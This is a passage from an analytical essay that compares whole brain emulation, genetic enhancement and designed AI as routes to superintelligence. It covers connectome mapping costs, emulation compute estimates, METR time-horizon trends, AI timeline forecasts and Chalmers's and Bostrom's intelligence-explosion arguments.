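The wiring diagram leaves out much of what a modeller needs, including the strength of each connection and the signals that travel outside the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread between cells that share no synapse. One team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that one would not predict from the wiring diagram.

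Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, so one animal's map does not quite fit another's recordings. A leading dataset covers about 150 neurons in each of roughly 60 worms, for only 16 minutes per worm.

Another approach is to ignore the biology and train an artificial neural network on the recordings. Researchers trained one on data from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how much predictions improved with more data, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it learns patterns in the activity without reproducing what causes them.

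Zanichelli and colleagues blame missing data and scattered effort for the slow progress in emulating the worm, whose wiring diagram has been available for 40 years. Scientists could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and no single laboratory has all the skills the work requires. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their explanation is plausible, but the slow progress could also mean that emulation is hopeless. Testing their explanation would require someone to fund a large, coordinated worm project and see whether the resulting model works.

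### What the virtual fly showed

The best evidence that a wiring map can predict behaviour comes from fruit flies. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it.

In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a running model from 127,400 of these neurons. They used the simplest kind of model neuron and took the relative strength of each connection from the map. They set each neuron to excite or inhibit its neighbours according to the neurotransmitter it probably releases. The one number left to adjust scaled the strength of every synapse. They tuned it until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80 percent of its maximum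 rate.

The team then compared the model with experiments on living flies. These tested which neurons respond to a taste, what happens when researchers silence particular neurons, and which neurons trigger feeding or grooming. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases. It had only one adjustable number, so it could not simply have been fitted to that many results. The wiring must therefore contain much of the information about these circuits.

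However, feeding and grooming are two of the fly's best-understood behaviours, so the result may not extend to the rest of the brain. The model's neurons do not fire until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also omits direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state, such as how hungry it is.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is a senior scientist, presented a virtual fly with a brain of this kind. According to ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the brain had 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections and controlled a simulated body that researchers in Lausanne had developed. In the company's video, the fly stretches its legs in a sandbox, rubs its front legs together and drinks from a small bowl. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first whole-brain emulation to produce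 several behaviours. ITC.ua gives the earlier model's accuracy as 95 percent, but the 91 percent in the 2025 report is more reliable because Shiu co-wrote it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the virtual fly is an emulation. The FlyWire map covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The cord has about 33,000 neurons in males and contains the circuits that move the legs. Other software must therefore turn the brain's output into leg movements, and a video cannot show how much of the behaviour comes from that software.

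Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a brain model is correct. In 2025 another team made a virtual fly walk, fly and turn sharply without a brain map, using an artificial neural network that learned by imitation and trial and error. A better test of Eon's fly would be to silence the same neurons in the virtual fly and in living ones, and see whether both lose the same abilities.

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, sets a stricter standard in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He requires an emulation to include a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, the effects of hormones and some cells other than neurons, and changes in the wiring as the animal learns. When he wrote, no model had all of these. The 2024 model that Eon's work builds on lacks at least the last two.

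### Simulating mouse and human brains

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, which alone makes emulating its brain daunting. Researchers also have no foreseeable way to record a mouse's whole brain. A modeller who is unsure what a fly neuron does can usually find a way to measure it, but would have to rely on inference for most of a mouse's brain. This is a difference in kind, contrary to Wissner-Gross's argument that emulating a mouse becomes a question of scale once a fly's brain can sense and act in a simulation.

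Computers can already run networks of this size. SciTechDaily describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It models neurons in detail, including their branches, and has about a seventh as many neurons as a whole mouse brain. The Allen Institute, an American research organisation, supplied the data on cell types and on connections between regions. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse's cortex, so the simulation resembles mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse.

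Human-scale models simplify much more. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from one member's MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A Japanese group simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, at 1/578 of real speed. These projects show that a computer can hold a network as large as a human brain, but they are not evidence that such a network would think, because nobody knows the brain's real wiring.

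In May 2026 the Allen Institute published an estimate that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fly would take three to eight years, and one of a human would take a few decades.

### Why the estimated cost of a mouse map fell

Until recently, the cost of human labour seemed to rule out a complete map of even a mouse's brain. The largest mapped piece, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons, and proofreaders have fully checked only about 2 percent of them. Checking the local branches of one difficult cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, which costs about $400 at the outsourced proofreaders' wage of $10 an hour.

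In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain to map its whole connectome would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. In his 2025 essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimated that the full map would cost about $100 million and take about five years.

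He gives three reasons for the fall. Expansion microscopy uses a water-absorbing gel to swell brain tissue to as much as 20 times its normal size, so researchers can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes. Protein barcodes, from the non-profit research group E11 Bio, give neurons distinct combinations of proteins that researchers stain in different colours. If the software loses track of a neuron, it can find the same combination further along. PATHFINDER, a Google system, uses AI to do most of the proofreading.

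PATHFINDER accounts for most of the saving. It can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, which its developers claim is 84 times faster than before. If these are hours of human work, checking a mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take 6.5 million hours and cost $65 million at $10 an hour. At the older speed it would cost $5.5 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. Schons's total therefore looks consistent with the claimed speed.

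Schons's figure is best read as the price if all three methods work at full scale, which is uncertain. PATHFINDER's developers reported the gain in a preprint, using high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still have to validate it on different data. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse's brain is about 44,000 times larger. The 2025 report estimates that a comprehensive mouse programme, which would include more than mapping, would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

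A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger than a mouse's, so mapping it at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost about $300 billion. Uncompressed images at ten-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would bring the total to around 20 exabytes, an amount large technology companies already handle.

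### Frozen connections

Even a perfect map shows a brain at one moment, and most models keep the mapped connections fixed. Engineers can freeze an artificial neural network after training because it has already done its learning, but a living brain keeps learning. Some connections strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use, others change over minutes or hours, and synapses grow and disappear over days and weeks. The slower changes depend on more kinds of molecules, and scientists understand them less well.

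A person emulated with fixed connections between neurons might behave normally for seconds or minutes. The emulation might answer a question about its childhood, but it could not form a lasting memory of the conversation or learn a new skill, so it would be of little use for research that takes months.

To remove this limit, modellers need learning rules, which specify how each type of neuron changes after a given pattern of activity. These rules are hard to measure. Microscopes that can resolve every synapse work on dead tissue, so they cannot show the same synapse before and after learning. Researchers can study living neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not change as they would in a brain.

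A rough 2026 estimate, made with an AI's help, puts the cost of a million measurements on cultured neurons at about $100 million, and of a hundred million at $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements scientists would need to work out the brain's learning rules. People probably differ more in their wiring than in these rules, so scientists might be able to do most of this work once and use the results for everyone.

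Small errors in the emulation's rules could change the person, because the mind is sensitive to small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, interfere with forming new memories, and some antidepressants alter how people respond emotionally. Lack of sleep also makes it harder to retain what one has learned. But many people who lose considerable brain tissue through injury or surgery can still think and speak. This suggests that moment-to-moment thinking tolerates damage better than learning does, though the evidence is indirect because drugs affect ordinary signalling as well as learning.

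Errors in learning can also build up. If a faulty rule strengthened a connection by an extra 1 percent each day, and nothing corrected it, the connection would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that keep connections from growing too strong, so the actual error would probably be much smaller, but the emulation would need accurate copies of those mechanisms too.

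An emulation with slightly wrong rules might wake up as the original person and gradually become someone else. If it learned fear a little too easily, for example, it could become anxious and suspicious within months. Larger errors might push it into states that no living brain can enter, with unpredictable effects. Friends who talked to it on the first day might notice nothing wrong, so its makers would have to watch it for months or years before they could trust it.

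### What an emulation would cost to run

A human emulation would also need an enormous computer. The same rough estimate assumes a brain with 170 trillion synapses, each of which a detailed model might update 10,000 times a second. At eight calculations per update, that comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, or the full output of roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

Most of those updates would be wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second and its synapses do little in between. A more efficient program would update a synapse only when a spike reached it. The chips would still have to store the state of every synapse, so memory would become the limit. The estimate is that about 20,000 chips would be enough. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

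20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

Running the emulation continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. This estimate assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has tested. If those synapses had to be kept, the emulation would need about 40,000 chips and cost $80,000 an hour, or about $700 million a year.

The 2025 report allows a partial check. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one mouse neuron and its connections need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 H100s. They also agree that memory and the connections between chips limit simulations of mammal brains more than calculating speed does.

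The number of synapses is less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole human brain, so 170 trillion is near the bottom. At the top of the range, the emulation would need about 120,000 H100s and cost $235,000 an hour. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 5,600 of them could replace 20,000 H100s, but each one costs more to rent.

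Speed is also limited, because the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At five times human speed, it would have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for exchanging signals with the other chips. At ten times, it would have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation takes. An early emulation would therefore run at no more than about five times human speed, far below the 1,000 times that Robin Hanson suggested for emulations in general. Later emulations with simpler models or specialised hardware may reach Hanson's figure.

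At five times human speed, each hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $8,000, about 40 times as much as hiring an expert at $200 an hour. Computing power would also limit the number of copies. If the world had the equivalent of 40 million H100s, 1 percent of them could run only 20 emulations.

### How long it would take with AGI's help

An AGI could speed up much of the work, including proofreading, designing experiments and programming the model, but it could not skip the physical steps. By the 2026 estimate, building a human emulation would take at least six months after AGI arrived, even with about $10 billion of equipment and success at the first attempt, and would probably take over a year.

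Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can study learning rules in them. A team would then want to emulate a mouse before a human, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not rescan it for a molecule they had missed. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys. Chemically preparing a human brain for scanning would take several more weeks.

Imaging a human brain within a year would require thousands of microscopes. The best light-based method in the 2025 report took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in enough detail to trace every neuron. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another system in the report collects images about 56 times faster, but not yet in enough detail. If engineers combined that speed with the first method's detail, 16,000 microscopes could scan the brain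 in a year, and their parts would cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

The estimate of about a year also assumes an AI well above human level that removes nearly every delay except the physical ones. An AGI that only matched human researchers would solve the problem of learning rules at closer to their pace, so the wait could be considerably longer.

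## The argument that AI will arrive first

The argument that designed AI will be the first superintelligence has four premises. First, designed AI is closer to superintelligence than the other routes. Second, the other routes include biological or physical steps that more money cannot speed up much. Third, AI attracts far more money and people. Fourth, nothing will stop AI development for long. The last premise matters most, because a long enough halt would cancel AI's other advantages.

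### How far AI still has to go

The most closely watched measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. It then fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. The agents usually finish several times faster than people.

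AI time horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam traces the 80 percent horizon from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

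The growth trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth look too impressive, but the best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago.

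Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 analysis, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam notes that each doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

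In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI progress had sped up. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

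Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

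Naam's main objection is that AI does far worse on real work than on tests. Google and OpenAI have both released data on how well AI handles their staff's tasks. From these data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from Epoch's index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

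OpenAI's results on longer tasks are more favourable to AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so by that measure the length of task that AI can sometimes manage more than doubled in seven months. AI's ability to do long tasks occasionally seems to be improving faster than its ability to do short ones reliably, and a company that wants to replace its researchers needs both.

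Judgment is a second weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's newest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models do much better in mathematics, where a computer can check each step. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, AI has helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which had been open for more than 160 years.

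These weaknesses mean that AI is further from superintelligence than the test results suggest. But the premise requires only that AI be closer than the other routes. AI already does part of the work of a research company, while no computer model of a worm reproduces everything the worm does, and nobody has raised anyone's IQ by 30 points. AI is therefore the closest, unless it turns out that more training cannot fix its judgment.

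### Fast and slow forecasts for AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its latest update in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Such AI would be very close to superintelligence.

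Their dates have moved a great deal within one year:

- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, their earlier scenario. They later raised this to about 75 percent.
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
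- In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 percent.

The November change came mainly from METR's work at Anthropic. The group's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by then, so either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The group also tried several simple extrapolations. Most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but they are not fully independent, since several use recent data from Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would still be surprised if there were none by the end of 2028.

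A much later date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. AGI here has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80 percent. Combining the two expert medians gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050:

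0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The forecasts differ partly because the two groups use different definitions. An AI that replaces AI researchers need not outperform nearly all lawyers, accountants and translators. But the groups also disagree about what will happen. The AI Futures Project thinks AI better than top experts at virtually everything may well exist within about a year, and such an AI would also meet the institute's standard. The main disagreement is over how quickly automated AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else, including work where success is slow or difficult to measure.

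The experts' date is less conservative than it looks. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom cited a survey of leading AI researchers that gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, defined only as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The experts' median forecast in 2026 is for the same year, 2050, but for a much harder achievement. That forecast was also made before METR's November findings, though nobody knows how much those would change it.

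### When emulation might arrive

Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, put the median year for the first emulation technology at 2064, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. The date probably comes from a statistical model that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* described as recent in 2014. If so, it predates the fruit fly connectome and the fall in the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain, which might justify an earlier date. It also predates another decade without a successful worm emulation, which might justify a later one.

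In a more recent but less precise forecast, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report on emulation, writes in Asimov Press that the first human brain will probably run on a computer in the next few decades. He says the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. His forecast may be too early if emulation needs more detail than he expects. The physicist Richard Jones argues that engineers would have to simulate individual molecules, which he considers infeasible.

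Opinion on emulation differed widely between groups in an older poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose more than one. Forty-six percent of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, compared with 0 percent of respondents from the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The groups gave very similar answers about the other approaches.

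The 46 percent who chose emulation in the poll may not all have expected it to come first, since some might have chosen it because brain research could help designers of AI. The poll also left out enhanced humans. The conference-goers had probably thought more about emulation than the leading researchers had, but they had chosen to attend a specialised conference, so neither group is a neutral sample.

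### Steps that money cannot shorten

The clearest case of a delay that money cannot remove is the 20 years or so that enhanced children would need to grow up.

Emulation fits the premise less well. Much of the work is imaging, which a project with twice as many microscopes could finish in half the time. The remaining delays come from steps that must be done in order, such as testing the method on an animal before scanning a person.

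AI development has slow steps too. Companies have to build data centres, and the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. But an AI company can release a useful model every few months and learn from its mistakes each time, whereas a mistake in an embryo method might not show until the child starts school. This faster learning supports the premise better than a count of physical steps would.

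### Money and people

By a rough 2026 estimate, brain emulation receives funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide, while AI receives hundreds of billions. At OpenAI's list prices, the 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth of AI a day in October 2026. At that rate, six researchers would use about $35 million worth in 250 working days, which is on the scale of emulation's entire annual funding.

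However, a neglected field may need little money to catch up. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen guessed that making strong genetic enhancement technically ready would cost $200 million to $1 billion, less than 1 percent of what AI receives in a year. A few rich donors could pay for it. AI progress is also very expensive, and if Imas and Garicano are right about how much of the recent gains came from spending, progress could slow when investors stop increasing their funding.

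The funding gap is therefore better evidence of where work is happening now than of which route must get there first. Closing the gap for embryo methods would allow the first enhanced children to be conceived sooner, but they would still take about twenty years to grow up. Closing it for emulation could make a much bigger difference.

### Could anything stop AI for long?

By late 2026 some of the people building AI wanted its development to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development, with proposals for legislation. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI suggested companies pace themselves using a common measure of how well their models predict text. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. The AI Futures Project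 wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

None of this stopped companies from releasing new models. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and users were praising Google's new Gemini Neon. The companies also have reasons to keep going as long as their rivals do. A halt in one country would not bind another, and the AI Futures Project warns that China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

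A serious objection is that governments or companies could act together to slow AI. A disaster could change politics quickly, and a slowdown of a year or two no longer seems far-fetched when the heads of leading companies are asking for something like it. But if the fast forecasts are right, that delay would not let another route overtake AI. The halt would have to last a generation, during which better chips and published research would make it easier to break.

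### The race in numbers

If strong embryo methods were ready between 2031 and 2036, as Benson-Tilsen's guess implies, the first enhanced people would turn 20 between about 2052 and 2057, which is close to a best case.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | Compared with the first strongly enhanced adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 25 to 30 years earlier |
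| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably by the end of 2028 | 24 to 29 years earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2047, if before 2100 | 5 to 10 years earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050, if before 2100 | 2 to 7 years earlier |
| Sandberg | emulation technology | 2064 | 7 to 12 years later |

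Every date for AI in the table is earlier than the date for the first enhanced adults. If AI is on course to arrive in 2027, a halt would have to last about 25 years for enhanced adults to come first. If the experts' median date is right, a delay of two to seven years would be enough.

The experts' uncertainty makes it more plausible that enhanced people come first than their median forecast alone suggests. If the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, there is a 60 percent chance that it arrives later or never. Enhanced adults would also have to arrive on time, so their chance of coming first is lower than 60 percent. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the best-case embryo schedule has a one-in-four chance of holding and that the two questions are independent, the chance that enhanced adults come first on that schedule is about 15 percent, even using the slow forecast.

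Naam's figures can also be used to estimate how slow AI progress would have to be for an enhanced human mind to come first. In April 2026 Kokotajlo guessed that fully automated coding would need an 80 percent horizon of about a year, or roughly 2,000 working hours. Reaching that from Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI would take a 7,500-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. AI would get there in early 2031 if real-world horizons doubled every four months, in 2039 if they doubled every year, and in 2052 if they doubled every two years.

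This calculation is rough because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be. Kokotajlo's guess is also based on METR's tests, which are easier than real work, so applying it to OpenAI's tasks probably makes AI look slower than he would expect. Even so, AI progress would have to slow a great deal before enhanced adults could catch up.

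Even if these people reached adulthood before AI became superintelligent, an IQ of 200 would not make them superintelligences. An enhanced human could be the first superintelligence only if AI stayed below that level even longer, while someone developed a much stronger enhancement.

### What could put another route first

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known dissenter from the view that AI will arrive before brain emulation. AISafety.info reports that, as of 2024, he expected emulated humans to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. He guessed that emulation would be available within a century and thought designed AGI might take even longer, so his prediction depends more on slow progress in AI than on fast progress in brain science.

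Brain emulation is worth taking seriously because, as Bostrom noted in The Conversation, it needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, since engineers would copy a mind that already works. Progress could also be abrupt. A commenter under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compared emulation to picking the lock on someone else's advanced technology, where better lock-picking gains nothing until the door opens. If so, poor performance is a less reliable sign of how much work remains for today's brain models than it would be for an AI.

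Hanson's 2024 view looks weaker now that AI agents have begun, in the two years since, to do real research tasks. The word "cheap" also makes his view hard to test. An expensive AGI could arrive before emulation without contradicting him, and an early emulation costing tens of thousands of dollars an hour would not be cheap either. AISafety.info adds that researchers would probably learn enough from modelling the brain to build brain-inspired AI before they could copy a person exactly.

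A long stall in AI would help every other route. It might happen because models never acquire good judgment, investors lose patience or governments enforce a lasting halt. Enhanced people would not necessarily arrive before emulations. If Schons's "few decades" means three, the first human emulation would arrive around 2055, within a few years of the first strongly enhanced adults.

A surge of funding for brain mapping could break that tie. AISafety.info points to a concrete plan for emulation by 2040 and to a discussion of the barriers. If the plan succeeded on schedule, emulation would arrive about 12 years before enhanced adults and 10 years before the experts' median date for AGI. But the funding would have to come soon, and AI would still arrive first if either of the fast AI forecasts is right.

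A method that raised the intelligence of adults would most improve the chance that enhanced humans arrive before AI, because it would remove the 20-year wait. Editing genes in the adult brain is one candidate, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence. If a method were ready between 2031 and 2036, it could enhance trained scientists 14 to 19 years before the experts' median date for AGI. That would still be at least four years after the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

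## Could an enhanced human start an intelligence explosion?

An enhanced human would start an intelligence explosion only if their extra intelligence led to a smarter mind, which led to a still smarter one, with each round coming faster than the last. One enhanced person is a single step, and whether more follow depends on how much effort goes into the next improvement and how difficult it is.

Bostrom expressed this as a simple relation, given in *Superintelligence 6*:

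rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

The effort can come from outside, as when engineers improve a program, or from the mind itself. Suppose the mind does all the work, and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. If resistance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if resistance falls or effort grows faster than intelligence does.

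An enhanced person would at first do only a small share of a field's work. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a newcomer who did the work of ten would speed up the field by about 2 percent. Doubling the effort would take 50 such newcomers, and many more in larger fields.

### What makes a method extendible

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) added that the method that produces the first mind must be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make children more intelligent. Emulation doesn't obviously qualify either, because once a copy thinks as the original did, copying the brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning probably does qualify, since engineers can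 improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Chalmers expected brain enhancement to be at best the first stage of an explosion. Living tissue limits how fast a brain can work, and the brain's architecture may impose other limits, so at some point further improvement would require a mind without a biological core.

Ten rounds of embryo selection could in theory bring a large gain in intelligence in about five years, but they would amount to one large step rather than recursive self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems improve, counts self-improvement as recursive only if gains continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. Embryos don't help to select the next batch, and the same scientists could carry out all ten rounds without becoming more intelligent themselves. A second step would begin only when the resulting adults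 found a way to improve brains that the scientists had missed.

Chalmers's most important assumption is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create intelligence, which he called a proportionality thesis. He thought this plausible because small differences between people can lead to huge differences in what they design. Alan Turing's ideas led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing comparable. But Chalmers also took diminishing returns seriously. If a 10 percent gain allowed only a 5 percent gain in the next round, then 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

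The thesis is less convincing for people than for programs. Getting better at programming lets a program work on its own code, but it doesn't let a person rewrite their own brain. To make other people cleverer, an enhanced person would need to be good at genetics or neuroscience, which depend on experiments. Even someone with an IQ of 200 could not deduce which gene variants raise intelligence without genetic data from very many people.

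### Ten rounds of improvement

The length of a round matters as much as the gain from it. If each round raises ability by 10 percent, ten rounds multiply it by about 2.6:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

| Route | What one round includes | Assumed length | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes before birth | conceiving children, raising them and training them as researchers | 20 years | two centuries |
| Brain implants | designing a device, surgery and a trial | 5 years | 50 years |
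| Designed AI | changing the software or its training, then testing it | 1 month | 10 months |

A round of genetic enhancement may take longer than 20 years. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* estimated that people need 16 years to develop their full reasoning ability and 20 more to gain the experience of a chief hardware architect. At 36 years a round, ten rounds would take 360 years. Five years for an implant round is a guess, since no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. Software rounds could take days to months, depending on whether engineers adjust an existing model or train a new one.

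Bostrom calls a rise from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Both biological routes would be slow under the assumptions in the table.

Larger gains per round would help the biological routes less than one might expect, because each round takes about 20 years. Software that improved by only 1 percent a month would be 11 times as able by the time the first enhanced generation started work. To keep up, that generation would have to be 11 times as able as its parents.

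The example is also too simple. At a constant 10 percent a month, software would be 8.6 billion times as able after 20 years, which is not believable, so the gains would have to shrink or the rounds get longer well before then. One reason to expect this, given by another commenter under *Superintelligence 6*, is that easy improvements, such as buying more hardware or reading the whole Internet, would probably be used up before an AI reached human level.

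The example also treats ability as a quantity that can be multiplied, but IQ scores only rank people, and Chalmers admitted that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The example also leaves out growth in the number of researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate even as discoveries get harder, if more people work in parallel and share their results. A generation of enhanced scientists would benefit from this, but so would AI researchers.

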